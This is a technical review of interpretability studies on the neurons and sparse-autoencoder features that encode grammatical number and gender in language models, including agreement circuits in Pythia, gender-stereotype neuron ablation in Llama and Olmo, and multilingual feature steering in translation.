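Adding a single adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", broke the circuit, and sufficiency fell to 42%. The gap went from 3.70 to 0.56, so on average the model still preferred the verb that fitted the original subject. The researchers suspect that the last eight neurons only work directly after a noun phrase. If so, neuron 1160 promotes plural verbs after nouns but not after "often", where other neurons do this instead. They suggest keeping the rest of the circuit and searching for new neurons after the adverb, but they have not done this.

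### The same accuracy with different neurons

The Pythia models are convenient for studying training because their developers published many intermediate versions. Yao and colleagues examined pythia-1b at several points over its 143,000 training steps. It learned agreement by step 2,000, when it chose the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs. At the end of training the figure was 94.8%. In the meantime, the neurons and heads behind this behaviour changed a great deal:

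| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | below 4% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The second column gives the smallest number of top-ranked neurons at the subject that reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. The researchers tested only powers of two and interpolated between them, so small differences mean little. The last two columns give the lower of each head's two scores.

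The model first solved agreement with hundreds of neurons and later with a few dozen, while a different attention head took over carrying their signal. Of the 21 neurons needed at step 18,000, 18 were still in the final set. To trace the signal's route, the researchers swapped a neuron's activation twice, once normally and once while holding a head's contribution at its original value. The part of the effect that disappeared the second time must have passed through that head. Most of the signal went through layer 15 early in training and through layer 13 by the end.

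Ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, which differ only in their random seeds, showed a similar pattern. They needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000, and eight of them needed between 6 and 58 at the end. The decline was not always steady, and in one version the count rose from 23 to 48 late in training. The most important head changed in six of the ten.

The other two versions had sudden setbacks during training. In one of these, 12 plural neurons were enough at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, and the two sets had no neuron in common. The setback had not harmed the model's verb agreement.

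"The plural neuron" can therefore only refer to a neuron in one model at one stage of its training. Even a neuron that keeps responding to plurals can affect the verb through different parts of the network at different stages. Anyone who fine-tunes a model after finding its number neurons should test them again before using them to control its output.

### Neurons or learned features

Many researchers don't use neurons as their units because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons stores the concepts as directions instead. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons, so polysemanticity does not prove superposition.

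If superposition is widespread, clamping a neuron that responds to plurals would also disturb any unrelated concepts that share it. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to avoid this by learning a separate feature for each concept. The case for such features rests partly on early results that Cammarata recounts and disputes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023 a study of a small language model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 points for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

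For agreement, Arora and colleagues found that once they used relevance patching, circuits of MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features with the same performance, both in Llama and in two Gemma models from Google. Earlier comparisons had favoured features partly because they treated the entries of MLP outputs as the neurons. Features also only approximate the model's internal state, leaving an error that nobody can interpret. But a neuron in a small circuit can still have more than one meaning, as with the neuron for English plurals and *podem*. The researchers concede that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

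Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has done preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open model, and estimates that about 90% of its neuron "poles" have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A neuron's positive values are one pole and its negative values are the other. According to the essay, these figures depend on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. If its poles are counted separately, the Llama neuron in layer 19 could be described as having one job per pole. This description is reasonable if the experimenter controls the sign, but an intervention that moves the neuron from negative to positive would involve both jobs.

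The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more detailed evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each word through only a few of its many MLP blocks, or "experts". Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or clearly dominant role, though the researchers acknowledge that some are polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that would activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activations from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.

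The 95% comes from a fairly easy test, since a description such as "names of objects" might be enough to pick out the right text from random text. A harder test for a plural neuron would be to separate passages with "keys" from the same passages with "key". The 73% is more relevant here because it measures the effect on the model, but it covers only strong activations.

The 92.2% is also less general than it seems. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the Goodfire group left untouched the one expert that processes every word. With that expert included, the group's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. A better selection would need 12% for the same loss. In 17 models without separate experts, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons per word, and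 the largest about 286,000. These figures are consistent with a circuit of 18 neurons, because predicting every next word takes far more neurons than choosing between "is" and "are". In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody knows whether Goodfire's methods would work on commercial models with unpublished designs.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's state. For example, one neuron in a version of Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and John, the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

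This result is encouraging for changing number through neurons, because unwanted changes come from a neuron's output, not from what activates it. It is also consistent with neuron 1160 in pythia-1b, whose output raises "are", "were" and "have" together. But the 1% figure depends on the J-lens, the tool Shone and Dunlap used to read the outputs. The J-lens averages gradients over many positions in a text, and Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. It may also be poorly suited to the plural detectors at the subject, because it lists the words a neuron promotes, and these detectors affect the verb only after an attention head has moved their signal.

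A second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared neurons with trained tools on safety tasks. Neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but their outputs steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The steering result matters more here, because changing a plural into a singular is a steering task. It is still an open question whether that result holds for grammar. One could test this by exchanging equal numbers of neurons and learned features in the same sentences, then comparing the changes in the verb and in everything else.

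## Neurons for gendered and neutral pronouns in large language models

A language model can choose "are" after "keys" because the noun is plural, but the text often doesn't determine which pronoun to use. "She" fits "The sister said that" because a sister is female by definition. After "The nurse said that", the model can only rely on how writers usually refer to nurses. Researchers call the first kind of gender factual and the second stereotypical. English also has "they", which fits a person of any gender. A "gender neuron" could therefore represent a word such as "she", the fact that someone is female, or a stereotype.

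### From "nurse" to "man" in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied stereotypes about professions in several sizes of GPT-2. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the probabilities are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. Replacing "nurse" with "man" makes the ratio about 94 times as high.

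To measure how much of this effect passes through a neuron, the researchers kept "nurse" in the sentence but exchanged the neuron's activation for the one it has on "man". They defined neurons as entries in the vector that each layer produces for the profession word, not as values inside an MLP block. In GPT-2 small, exchanging 4% of the neurons had as large an effect as exchanging all of them. More than half of that 4% came from the word embeddings and the first layer, where the vector still mostly reflects which word the model has read.

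The effects of exchanging neurons one at a time added up to 4.0, against 112.3 for exchanging them all together. An effect of 1 means that the ratio doubled. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons amplify one another. But ratios multiply, so such a gap can appear even if the neurons don't interact. If 100 neurons each raise the ratio by 5%, their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.05^100, or about 131. The researchers report that their results held under other measures, so this may not be the whole explanation.

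They also replaced the profession with "person" and measured the probability of "they". The effect was spread fairly evenly across the layers, which they take as a sign that the model had not learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral reference. The test is confounded, though, because "they" in "The accountant said that they need to pay taxes" could refer to several other people.

"Nurse" is a job with a gender stereotype, while "man" is male by definition, so this exchange cannot separate the effect of a stereotype from the effect of a word's definition. Two studies from 2026 looked at neutral pronouns and at this distinction in newer models. Both use "neuron" to mean a value inside an MLP block.

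### Scoring neurons as feminine, masculine or neutral

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for three kinds of gender neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For the larger of its two datasets, InclusiveGender, GPT-4o wrote 8,600 sentences for each gender, such as "An adwoman explained that she trusted her creative instincts." Each sentence has one noun and at least one pronoun of that gender. The smaller dataset, GCGender, has 4,176 sentences, mostly about people with stereotyped traits. The researchers took the gendered sentences from earlier work and had another Llama model write neutral versions.

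They recorded each neuron's activation on every word and compared the sentences of one gender, *g*, with those of the other two, here called "rest". The exclusivity score combines three measures:

- effect size: *d* = (μ_*g* − μ_rest) / √((σ²_*g* + σ²_rest) / 2)
- log-odds difference: Δ = log(*p*_*g* / (1 − *p*_*g*)) − log(*p*_rest / (1 − *p*_rest))
- relative difference: *r* = (μ_*g* − μ_rest) / (|μ_rest| + ε)

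Here μ is the neuron's average activation, σ² its variance, and *p* the share of words on which it is positive. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The researchers put the three measures on a common scale and combined them. A neuron counted as feminine if its feminine score was the highest of its three scores and it had a *d* of at least 0.5, a Δ of at least 0.7, and a positive activation on at least 8% of the words in feminine sentences.

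A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 2 on 3 of every 20 words in the feminine sentences and on 1 of every 100 words in the other sentences. Its activation is 0 on all other words.

| | Feminine sentences | Other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Variance | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Share of words with a positive activation | 15% | 1% |

Then *d* = 0.28 / √0.275 = 0.53, Δ = −1.73 + 4.60 = 2.86 (before rounding) and *r* is about 14, so the neuron passes. If it were active on only two of every 20 words in the feminine sentences, *d* would drop to 0.40 and the neuron would fail, assuming that the thresholds apply to the raw values. The InclusiveGender sentences are about 19 words long and need only two gendered words, so the rule could reject a neuron that responds only to "adwoman" and "she" and accept one that is also active on unrelated words.

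The method could also select the wrong neurons, because the feminine, masculine and neutral sentences in InclusiveGender are not minimal pairs. A neuron might score as feminine only because the feminine sentences happen to mention different things. The method could also miss relevant neurons, because the score favors high activations, and a neuron in Llama can carry a signal in strongly negative ones.

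The method typically selected less than 0.5% of the neurons. On InclusiveGender, the first six layers contained 47% of the selected neurons in Llama and 78% in Qwen. On GCGender, the figures were 41% and 91%, although Llama had another 43% in its last six layers.

You et al. infer that the models process gender mainly in the early layers. Their evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the neurons that detect gendered words are mainly in those layers. They recorded activations while the models read sentences that already contained "she" or "policewoman", so their method should mostly find neurons that detect such words. Neurons that help a model write "she" could be elsewhere.

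### A test in which the prompt names the gender

To test the neurons, You and colleagues asked each model to rewrite sentences in a feminine, masculine or neutral "tone", preferring nouns and pronouns of that gender. They ran each request once normally and once with the neurons for the other two genders masked (switched off). They then counted words from lists of 139 masculine, 127 feminine and 112 neutral terms. The table shows words of the requested gender as a percentage of all words, without and with masking.

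| Model and dataset | Feminine | Masculine | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, InclusiveGender | 7.98 → 8.15 | 5.91 → 5.93 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Llama, InclusiveGender | 7.55 → 8.44 | 13.22 → 13.55 | 22.44 → 22.13 |
| Qwen, GCGender | 4.06 → 4.12 | 2.51 → 2.69 | 6.43 → 6.42 |
| Llama, GCGender | 6.91 → 7.01 | 5.86 → 6.62 | 10.12 → 10.13 |

Most of these changes are tiny. Even the largest, for Llama's feminine rewrites, is about one extra feminine word per eight rewrites. When Llama wrote masculine versions of the InclusiveGender sentences, masking the feminine and neutral neurons had the opposite of its intended effect, raising the share of feminine words from 0.89% to 1.54%. The paper lists this change as −0.65 points, but its percentages and word counts both show a rise.

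You and colleagues also compared their method with two earlier ones. LAPE selects neurons whose probability of being active depends strongly on the gender, and sNeuron-TST selects those with the highest activations for each gender and drops the ones that overlap. For Qwen's feminine rewrites of InclusiveGender, these methods lowered the share of feminine words by 4.00 and 3.80 points. With sNeuron-TST, the share fell because masking had the side effect of lengthening the rewrites from about 26 words to about 54. The number of feminine words per rewrite rose from 2.10 to 2.27, so the lower share does not indicate a loss of control over gender.

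The criterion for success also favours weak interventions. You et al. wanted the share of the requested gender to stay level or rise and the other shares to fall, and they counted small unwanted changes in their method's favour. Masking neurons that do nothing would produce no unwanted changes. For Llama's neutral rewrites of GCGender, their method changed all three shares by 0.00 points, which they describe as the least leakage. They report no control with random neurons.

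Their human evaluation is more convincing. Two annotators judged 200 rewrites without knowing which ones came from the masked models:

| | Without masking | With masking |
|---|---|---|
| Only the requested gender | 85.4% and 86.9% | 99.0% and 94.4% |
| Meaning preserved | 98.0% and 93.4% | 100% and 85.9% |

Both annotators saw a clear improvement in gender, though one also saw a loss of meaning. But the models already produced the requested gender about 86% of the time without any masking, because the prompt specified it. The neurons could only account for the improvement beyond that, and without a random control it is unclear whether these particular neurons were responsible.

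A harder test would ask for a feminine rewrite while leaving only the masculine neurons active, or would not mention gender in the prompt. You et al. describe generating rewrites for every combination of request and mask, but they report only those in which the two match. Their results don't show whether the neurons control the gender of the output or encode gender without much effect on the output.

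The published examples show some side effects. When asked for a feminine version of "The fireman rescued the child and carried him to safety", the unmasked model changed the fireman to a "firewoman" and "him" to "her", although "him" refers to the child. With masking, the child became "the girl". In another example, a chairwoman became "the man", which has the requested gender but omits the role of chair.

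### Separating facts from stereotypes

Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, built a set of prompts to test whether a model uses the same neurons for factual and stereotypical gender. They varied both the source of the gender and the kind of word the model had to write:

| Source of the gender | Prompt for a pronoun | Prompt for "female" or "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The sister is nice, isn't | The sister identifies as |
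| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't | The nurse identifies as |

The stereotypes cover occupations such as nurse and pilot, and traits such as "nurturing" and "assertive". The factual prompts also use pronouns, names and words like "woman". In other prompts, the expected word was a name or a noun such as "mother", but the models gave it a probability of well under 1%, so the main tests cover the two kinds of output in the table. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

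They ranked MLP neurons with integrated gradients. If *w* is a neuron's activation and *P*(*x*) is the probability of the expected word with the neuron set to *x*, the score is

score = (*w* / 20) × Σ *P′*(*kw* / 20), summed over *k* = 1 to 20

where *P′* is the gradient of *P*. The formula moves the neuron from 0 to its natural value in 20 steps and multiplies the average gradient by the total distance. The result is approximately *P*(*w*) − *P*(0), which is the probability the model would lose if someone zeroed that neuron alone. If zeroing a neuron would lower the probability of "female" from 13% to 10%, its score is about 0.03.

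Which neurons ranked in the top 100 depended much more on the word the model had to write than on whether the gender was a fact or a stereotype. The factual prompts in the first two rows are those with nouns such as "sister".

| Lists compared | Shared neurons, Llama | Shared neurons, Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns: facts and stereotypes | 70 | 84 |
| "Female" or "male": facts and stereotypes | 57 | 76 |
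| Pronouns and "female" or "male" | 5 to 12 | 20 to 28 |

In Llama, the neurons that matter for writing "she" are mostly different from those that matter for writing "female", even though both words give the same information about the person.

Veloso and Schütze also looked at which words some of the shared neurons affect. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a neuron's output weights by the matrix the model uses to score words. These are some of the neurons that ranked highly for several kinds of pronoun prompt:

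| Neuron | Words at one end | Words at the other end |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo, layer 29, no. 6458 | her, she, hers | he, his, himself |
| Olmo, layer 28, no. 8701 | they, he, she | his, did, everyone |
| Olmo, layer 30, no. 5440 | him, them, her | he, she |
| Llama, layer 30, no. 13342 | him, German *ihn* and *ihm* | he |

Only the first of these neurons contrasts feminine words with masculine ones. The second promotes subject pronouns of any gender, including "they", and the last two separate "him" from "he". None of the five Llama neurons in the paper's full list has feminine words at one end and masculine words at the other. Selecting neurons for their effect on "she" could therefore turn up neurons for pronouns in general.

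These neurons are also in the last few layers, whereas You and colleagues found most of theirs in the early ones. The two methods probably pick out different stages, with the early neurons responding when the model reads gendered words and the late ones helping it write them. The agreement circuit in pythia-1b was similarly divided between plural detectors at the subject and later neurons that favour "are".

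### Ablating the stereotype neurons

If some neurons were dedicated to stereotypes, removing those neurons would be a convenient way to reduce a model's bias. Veloso and Schütze tested this by ablating the 50 neurons that ranked highest for stereotyped "female" and "male" prompts, such as one asking for the gender of "the nurturing person". They then had the model choose between the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the model preferred each option.

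| Model and ablation | Stereotypes: expected / opposite / neutral | Facts: expected / opposite / neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, intact | 78.8 / 21.3 / 0 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Llama, zero ablation | 52.5 / 17.5 / 30.0 | 89.6 / 5.5 / 4.9 |
| Llama, mean ablation | 68.8 / 28.8 / 2.5 | 98.9 / 1.1 / 0 |
| Olmo, intact | 77.5 / 16.3 / 6.3 | 98.9 / 1.1 / 0 |
| Olmo, zero ablation | 66.3 / 22.5 / 11.3 | 93.4 / 4.9 / 1.6 |
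| Olmo, mean ablation | 61.3 / 25.0 / 13.8 | 73.1 / 12.6 / 14.3 |

On the stereotype prompts, zero ablation in Llama shifted predictions from both "he" and "she" toward neutral words rather than swapping one gender for the other, so the neurons seem to support gendered words in general. Llama also became less accurate on prompts where the gender was clear, giving the wrong gender or a neutral word on about one in ten of them.

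The results depended heavily on whether the researchers set neurons to zero or to their average value (mean ablation). In Llama, mean ablation left nearly all the facts intact but affected stereotypes less than zeroing did. In Olmo, mean ablation harmed facts more than stereotypes, even though the researchers had selected the neurons for their role in stereotypes. Neither method reliably removed only the bias.

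Zeroing only ten neurons did less damage to facts. In Olmo, the rate of expected choices fell from 98.9% to 97.3% on facts and from 77.5% to 65.0% on stereotypes, where the drop was about as large as with 50 neurons. The probabilities suggest, however, that even a small intervention could not remove stereotypes and leave facts almost untouched. The next table gives the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words, in percentage points, before and after zeroing 50 neurons. The last two rows use sentences from DiFair, an earlier collection based on Wikipedia and Reddit.

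| Test sentences | Llama | Olmo |
|---|---|---|
| GKnow stereotypes | 21.8 → 7.5 (−66%) | 17.1 → 11.0 (−36%) |
| GKnow facts | 43.8 → 18.0 (−59%) | 40.0 → 23.4 (−42%) |
| DiFair, no clue to gender | 6.5 → 2.2 (−66%) | 9.6 → 4.8 (−50%) |
| DiFair, clear clue to gender | 45.6 → 15.3 (−66%) | 48.3 → 26.7 (−45%) |

In Llama, the gap shrank by about the same proportion whether the gender was a fact, a stereotype or a guess. The model's preference survived more often for facts only because it was stronger to begin with. In a possibly related result, Manna and colleagues found that ablating attention heads made translation models change a person's gender more often when that gender went against the stereotype.

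An ordinary bias benchmark can easily miss the damage to facts. Zeroing the 50 neurons appeared modestly successful on StereoSet, which offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated completion. Llama's preference for the stereotype fell from 65.4% to 60.6%, and its preference for the anti-stereotype rose from 20.2% to 23.1%. Yu and Ananiadou had used StereoSet to evaluate neuron editing in *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025), and Veloso and Schütze argue that such tests also need to measure factual gender.

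Removing a few neurons could also make a model less likely to use a pronoun at all. The researchers zeroed the top five neurons in Olmo and looked at the ten most likely next words after stereotype prompts that called for a pronoun. Personal pronouns among these words fell from 308 to 130, while verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344. A bias score that compares only "he" with "she" would not show this drop in pronouns.

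### Two control experiments

Zeroing 10 or 50 random neurons in Llama changed the average probabilities by no more than 0.02 percentage points, so the effects above depend on which neurons are zeroed. This control is easy to pass, however, because most of Llama's MLP neurons probably contribute little to any given pronoun. Zeroing 50 neurons that matter for some other kind of word would better test whether the damage is specific to gender.

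The second control tested stereotypes more directly. Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top 50 neurons that ranked highly for stereotyped "female" and "male" prompts but not for factual ones. The probability of the stereotypical answer rose from 67.7% to 68.0%, and the model's choices did not change. The neurons that had an effect were those shared by the factual and stereotyped prompts.

This is good evidence against a small set of powerful neurons that handle only stereotypes. It does not rule out many weak ones, or several that duplicate one another, because the ranking scores each neuron by the effect of changing only that neuron. The stereotype could also depend on attention heads, which this experiment did not change.

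### Where fact and stereotype might separate

The overlap between facts and stereotypes in the last layers is not very surprising, because the model has to raise the score of "she" before it can write it, whether the subject is a sister or a nurse. The neurons that do this will rank highly in both cases. Sharing them does not mean that the model represents "nurses are women" in the same way as "sisters are women". The difference could exist earlier, at the word "nurse" or "sister", and a search like the one used for plural detectors in pythia-1b might find it.

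Veloso and Schütze found some evidence of such a difference in larger circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks. For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's behaviour, then tested that set on other prompts. In Llama, the circuit for stereotyped pronouns recovered 87% to 97% of the behaviour on factual ones, while the circuits for factual pronouns recovered only 55% to 75% on stereotyped ones. Perhaps the stereotype prompts need the same connections as the factual prompts, plus an extra step from "nurse" to female. The stereotype circuit might also be larger. In Olmo, the difference was much smaller.

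A single neuron can also connect a fact to a stereotype. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) gives an example, found with *comparative neuron analysis*, which compares how much neurons contribute in two similar prompts. One MLP neuron has an activation of 3.39 on "A woman works as a" and 0.14 on "A man works as a", and the words it promotes most are all professions. The neuron responds to the gender stated in the prompt, but it contributes to a stereotyped choice of job. Removing it would reduce that bias but might also make the model worse at naming professions for women.

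Directions that combine many neurons may separate the two better. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, edited the MLP weights in some of the middle and upper layers of Llama models to remove stereotypes and keep factual gender. To measure the result, they fitted the equation

*P*(he) − *P*(she) = *a*ₛ × stereotype + *a*_f × fact + *b*

where human ratings place each word between −1 (female) and 1 (male) on both scales. The coefficients *a*ₛ and *a*_f measure how much stereotype and fact influence the pronoun. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

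| | Stereotype, *a*ₛ | Fact, *a*_f |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Earlier method, no protection for facts | 0.069 (−74%) | 0.090 (−73%) |
| New method | 0.140 (−47%) | 0.209 (−37%) |

The earlier method reduced the influence of stereotypes and of factual gender by almost the same proportion, much as zeroing 50 neurons did in the newer Llama. The new method is designed to preserve the directions most closely tied to factual gender. Limisiewicz and colleagues prove that this kind of edit would preserve factual gender completely if the two signals occupied perpendicular directions and were independent of each other given the model's internal state, but they consider this independence unlikely in a real model. In Llama 3 8B, the new method still removed more than a third of the influence of factual gender and left over half of the influence of stereotypes.

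## One plural or gender feature steering translation into several languages

The 2018 translation models each translated from English into a single language. A large language model translates between many languages with one set of weights, so it could have one internal representation of the plural for all its languages or a separate one for each. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations of number, gender and tense in Llama 3 8B, which was trained on text that was over 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built to support 23 languages. They then increased the activation of a single learned feature while Llama was translating and checked whether the number, gender or tense of the output changed.

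### Splitting an internal state into features

The group worked with features because it expected single neurons to have too many unrelated meanings, which other researchers dispute. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few features. Here the state, *x*, is the residual stream after the middle layer. It has 4,096 entries for each token (a word or part of a word). The autoencoder first computes an activation for every feature:

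*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*(*x* − *b*) + *c*)

The matrix *W* and the lists *b* and *c* come from training, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. The autoencoder then rebuilds the state from these activations:

*x* = *b* + Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*) *vᵢ* + ε(*x*)

Each *vᵢ* is a direction of length 1 that belongs to feature *i*, and ε(*x*) is the part of the state that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training makes both this error and the sum of the activations small:

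loss = ‖ε(*x*)‖ + λ Σ*ᵢ* *fᵢ*(*x*)

The second term keeps most features at zero on any given token, but it also shrinks the activations of the others. To avoid this, the group used a "gated" autoencoder, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, eight times the number of entries in the state.

Suppose a state has only three entries, *b* is zero, and the plural feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If the state on "keys" is (1.2, 1.6, 0.1), the autoencoder can describe it as 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) plus an error of (0, 0, 0.1). An experimenter who clamps the feature at 6 and keeps the error gets the new state (3.6, 4.8, 0.1). In general, clamping feature *i* at a value *a* gives

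new state = *x* + (*a* − *fᵢ*(*x*)) *vᵢ*

Clamping one feature therefore means moving the state along one direction, which usually changes many of its 4,096 entries at once.

### Which features the languages have in common

To find features for grammar, the group took sentences in 23 languages from Universal Dependencies, a collection of text with grammatical labels on every word. For each language and each grammatical category, such as number, the group trained a linear probe on the model's states summed across a sentence. It then estimated how much each feature influenced the probe's output and kept the 32 most influential.

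The probe reads the same layer that the autoencoder splits, so this influence has a simple form. If *w* is the list of the probe's weights, a feature's influence is

(*w* · *vᵢ*) × change in the feature's total activation over the sentence

This score doesn't take the model's later layers into account, so a feature can rank highly even if Llama doesn't use it to write plurals. Antverg and Belinkov found such a mismatch for neurons in multilingual BERT. Brinkmann and colleagues also found that some features with a strong effect on a probe had less effect on what the model wrote.

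The overlap between languages reached 50% for some categories. Overlap is the number of features two languages share divided by the number of distinct features in their two lists of 32, so an overlap of 50% means that about 21 features are on both lists (21/43 ≈ 49%). Two random lists of 32 would share 0.03 features on average. Overlap was greater for categories that more of the languages have, such as grammatical number. Most features mattered in only a few languages, but a small set mattered in nearly all. Feature 22860, for example, was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Overlap was similar in Llama and Aya, even though Llama was trained mostly on English.

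The group also ablated features and measured the probes' remaining accuracy. It counted a feature as shared if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages, which is a lenient criterion when the languages include both Spanish and Portuguese. Ablating all the shared features in Llama lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, and ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it almost as much, to 64%. But the group picked this quarter by the strength of each feature's influence as well as by its number of languages. Ablating these features may therefore have lowered accuracy because they were strong, regardless of how many languages shared them. Comparing them with equally strong features from a single language would distinguish the two explanations.

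On their project page, Brinkmann and colleagues describe this result as a drop in the model's own ability to predict grammatical properties such as subject-verb agreement. That description goes beyond the experiment, which measured the accuracy of the probes and did not test whether Llama still wrote "are" after "keys".

The autoencoders' training text may also have inflated the overlap. Its 250 million tokens were mostly English, so features that matter only in Turkish or Chinese had little chance to develop. The probes for those languages would then have to rely on features shared with English. To check the autoencoders' reconstructions, the group substituted them for Llama's states and measured how much of the model's predictive ability survived, on a scale where zeroing the states scores 0%. The score was 93% for English and French, 90% for German, 85% for Turkish and 81% for Chinese.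 Some of the information Llama uses to predict Turkish and Chinese text must therefore be in the error term.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders of the same design, trained on either English or multilingual text. The multilingual ones were better for making a model write in a chosen language, clearly in Gemma 2 9B and by a smaller margin in Llama 3.1 8B. The study did not test grammatical features, but its results give some reason to expect that a multilingual autoencoder would find more language-specific features, and so less overlap between languages.

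### Raising one feature during translation

For the translation test, Brinkmann and colleagues wrote minimal pairs in English, French, German and Turkish. These are examples, with the word that depends on the feature after the arrow:

| Feature | Sentence | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The scientist → discovers | The scientists → discover |
| Gender | Louis a accepté, parce → qu'il | Charlotte a accepté, parce → qu'elle |
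| Tense | Lukas geht, weil er → ist | Lukas ging, weil er → war |

The researchers used Turkish only for number and tense, because it has no grammatical gender. Llama's prompt contained two sample translations, followed by the sentence to translate. For each grammatical category, the researchers picked the shared feature whose activations were easiest to interpret. They clamped it at a multiple of the highest value it had reached on 20 million tokens of multilingual text. They did this only at the last position in the text, from which the model predicts the next token, and repeated it for every token of the translation. They tested each setting on 64 examples.

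Clamping a feature at a multiple of its maximum is a very strong intervention. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plural feature is usually at 2 after a plural subject and at 0 after a singular one, and that its highest recorded value is 6. Clamping it at twice the maximum, or 12, to make a singular plural gives a dose of 2(1 − 12)/(2 − 0) = −11, on the scale where an exchange has a dose of −1. The group tried different multiples and found that the best one depended on both the language and the grammatical feature. The languages may therefore share a direction for the plural but need different strengths for it to take effect.

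Steering with one feature often changed the translation as intended, but for some grammatical categories it often failed. It rarely changed categories it was not meant to change.

The researchers also tried the features on Flores-101, a collection of ordinary sentences in 101 languages. In one of their examples, Llama translates a French sentence about some animals into Spanish:

| Singular feature | Spanish output | Meaning |
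|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pocos los consideran dinosaurios porque tienen alas y pueden volar. | Few consider them dinosaurs because they have wings and can fly. |
| Raised | Pocos lo consideran como un dinosaurio, ya que tiene alas y puede volar. | Few consider it a dinosaur, since it has wings and can fly. |

The change is clean. The pronoun, the noun and both verbs that refer to the animals all become singular. *Pocos* ("few people") and its verb stay plural, as do the wings, even though the researchers raised the feature at every word, so the rest of the network evidently still determines where a singular makes sense. Spanish was not among the four languages in the main test.

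In a second example, an English sentence describes how Singapore's deputy prime minister, Wong Kan Seng, greeted a man who then held talks with the prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong. With a feminine feature raised, the German translation begins with *Sie* ("she") instead of *Er* ("he"), and both politicians become *Premierministerin*, a female prime minister. The German is grammatical, but all three people now have the wrong gender. The intervention acts on every word, so it cannot target one person. It also seems to make people feminine rather than nouns in general, because the German word for "issues" changed from the feminine *Angelegenheiten* to the neuter *Themen*.

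Other side effects involve vocabulary. When the researchers raised a past-tense feature in a translation from Turkish, "is showing" became "showed", as intended, but "plant" also became "reactor" and the smoke was no longer "rising". At extreme feature values, the output broke down, and the model could repeat one token endlessly. On the project page, Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge that the translation experiment took a lot of manual tuning.

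### How the group measured success

To score a translation, the researchers ran the finished text through an unmodified Llama and applied their probes. They counted a success if the label differed from that of the translation made without the intervention, for example past instead of present. Using the same probes that had found the features is less circular than it may seem, because the feature was no longer raised in the second run, so only a change in the text could change the label.

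The probes are still a poor substitute for reading the translations. Each gives one label to a whole sentence, although the sentence about dinosaurs contains both singular and plural words. Their input is also the sum of the states, which grows with the length of the text. If Llama repeated the same plural noun fifty times, the probe would probably score the result as very plural, and the test could count it as a success. The group chose few languages partly so that it could check translations by hand, which should have caught the worst of these cases.

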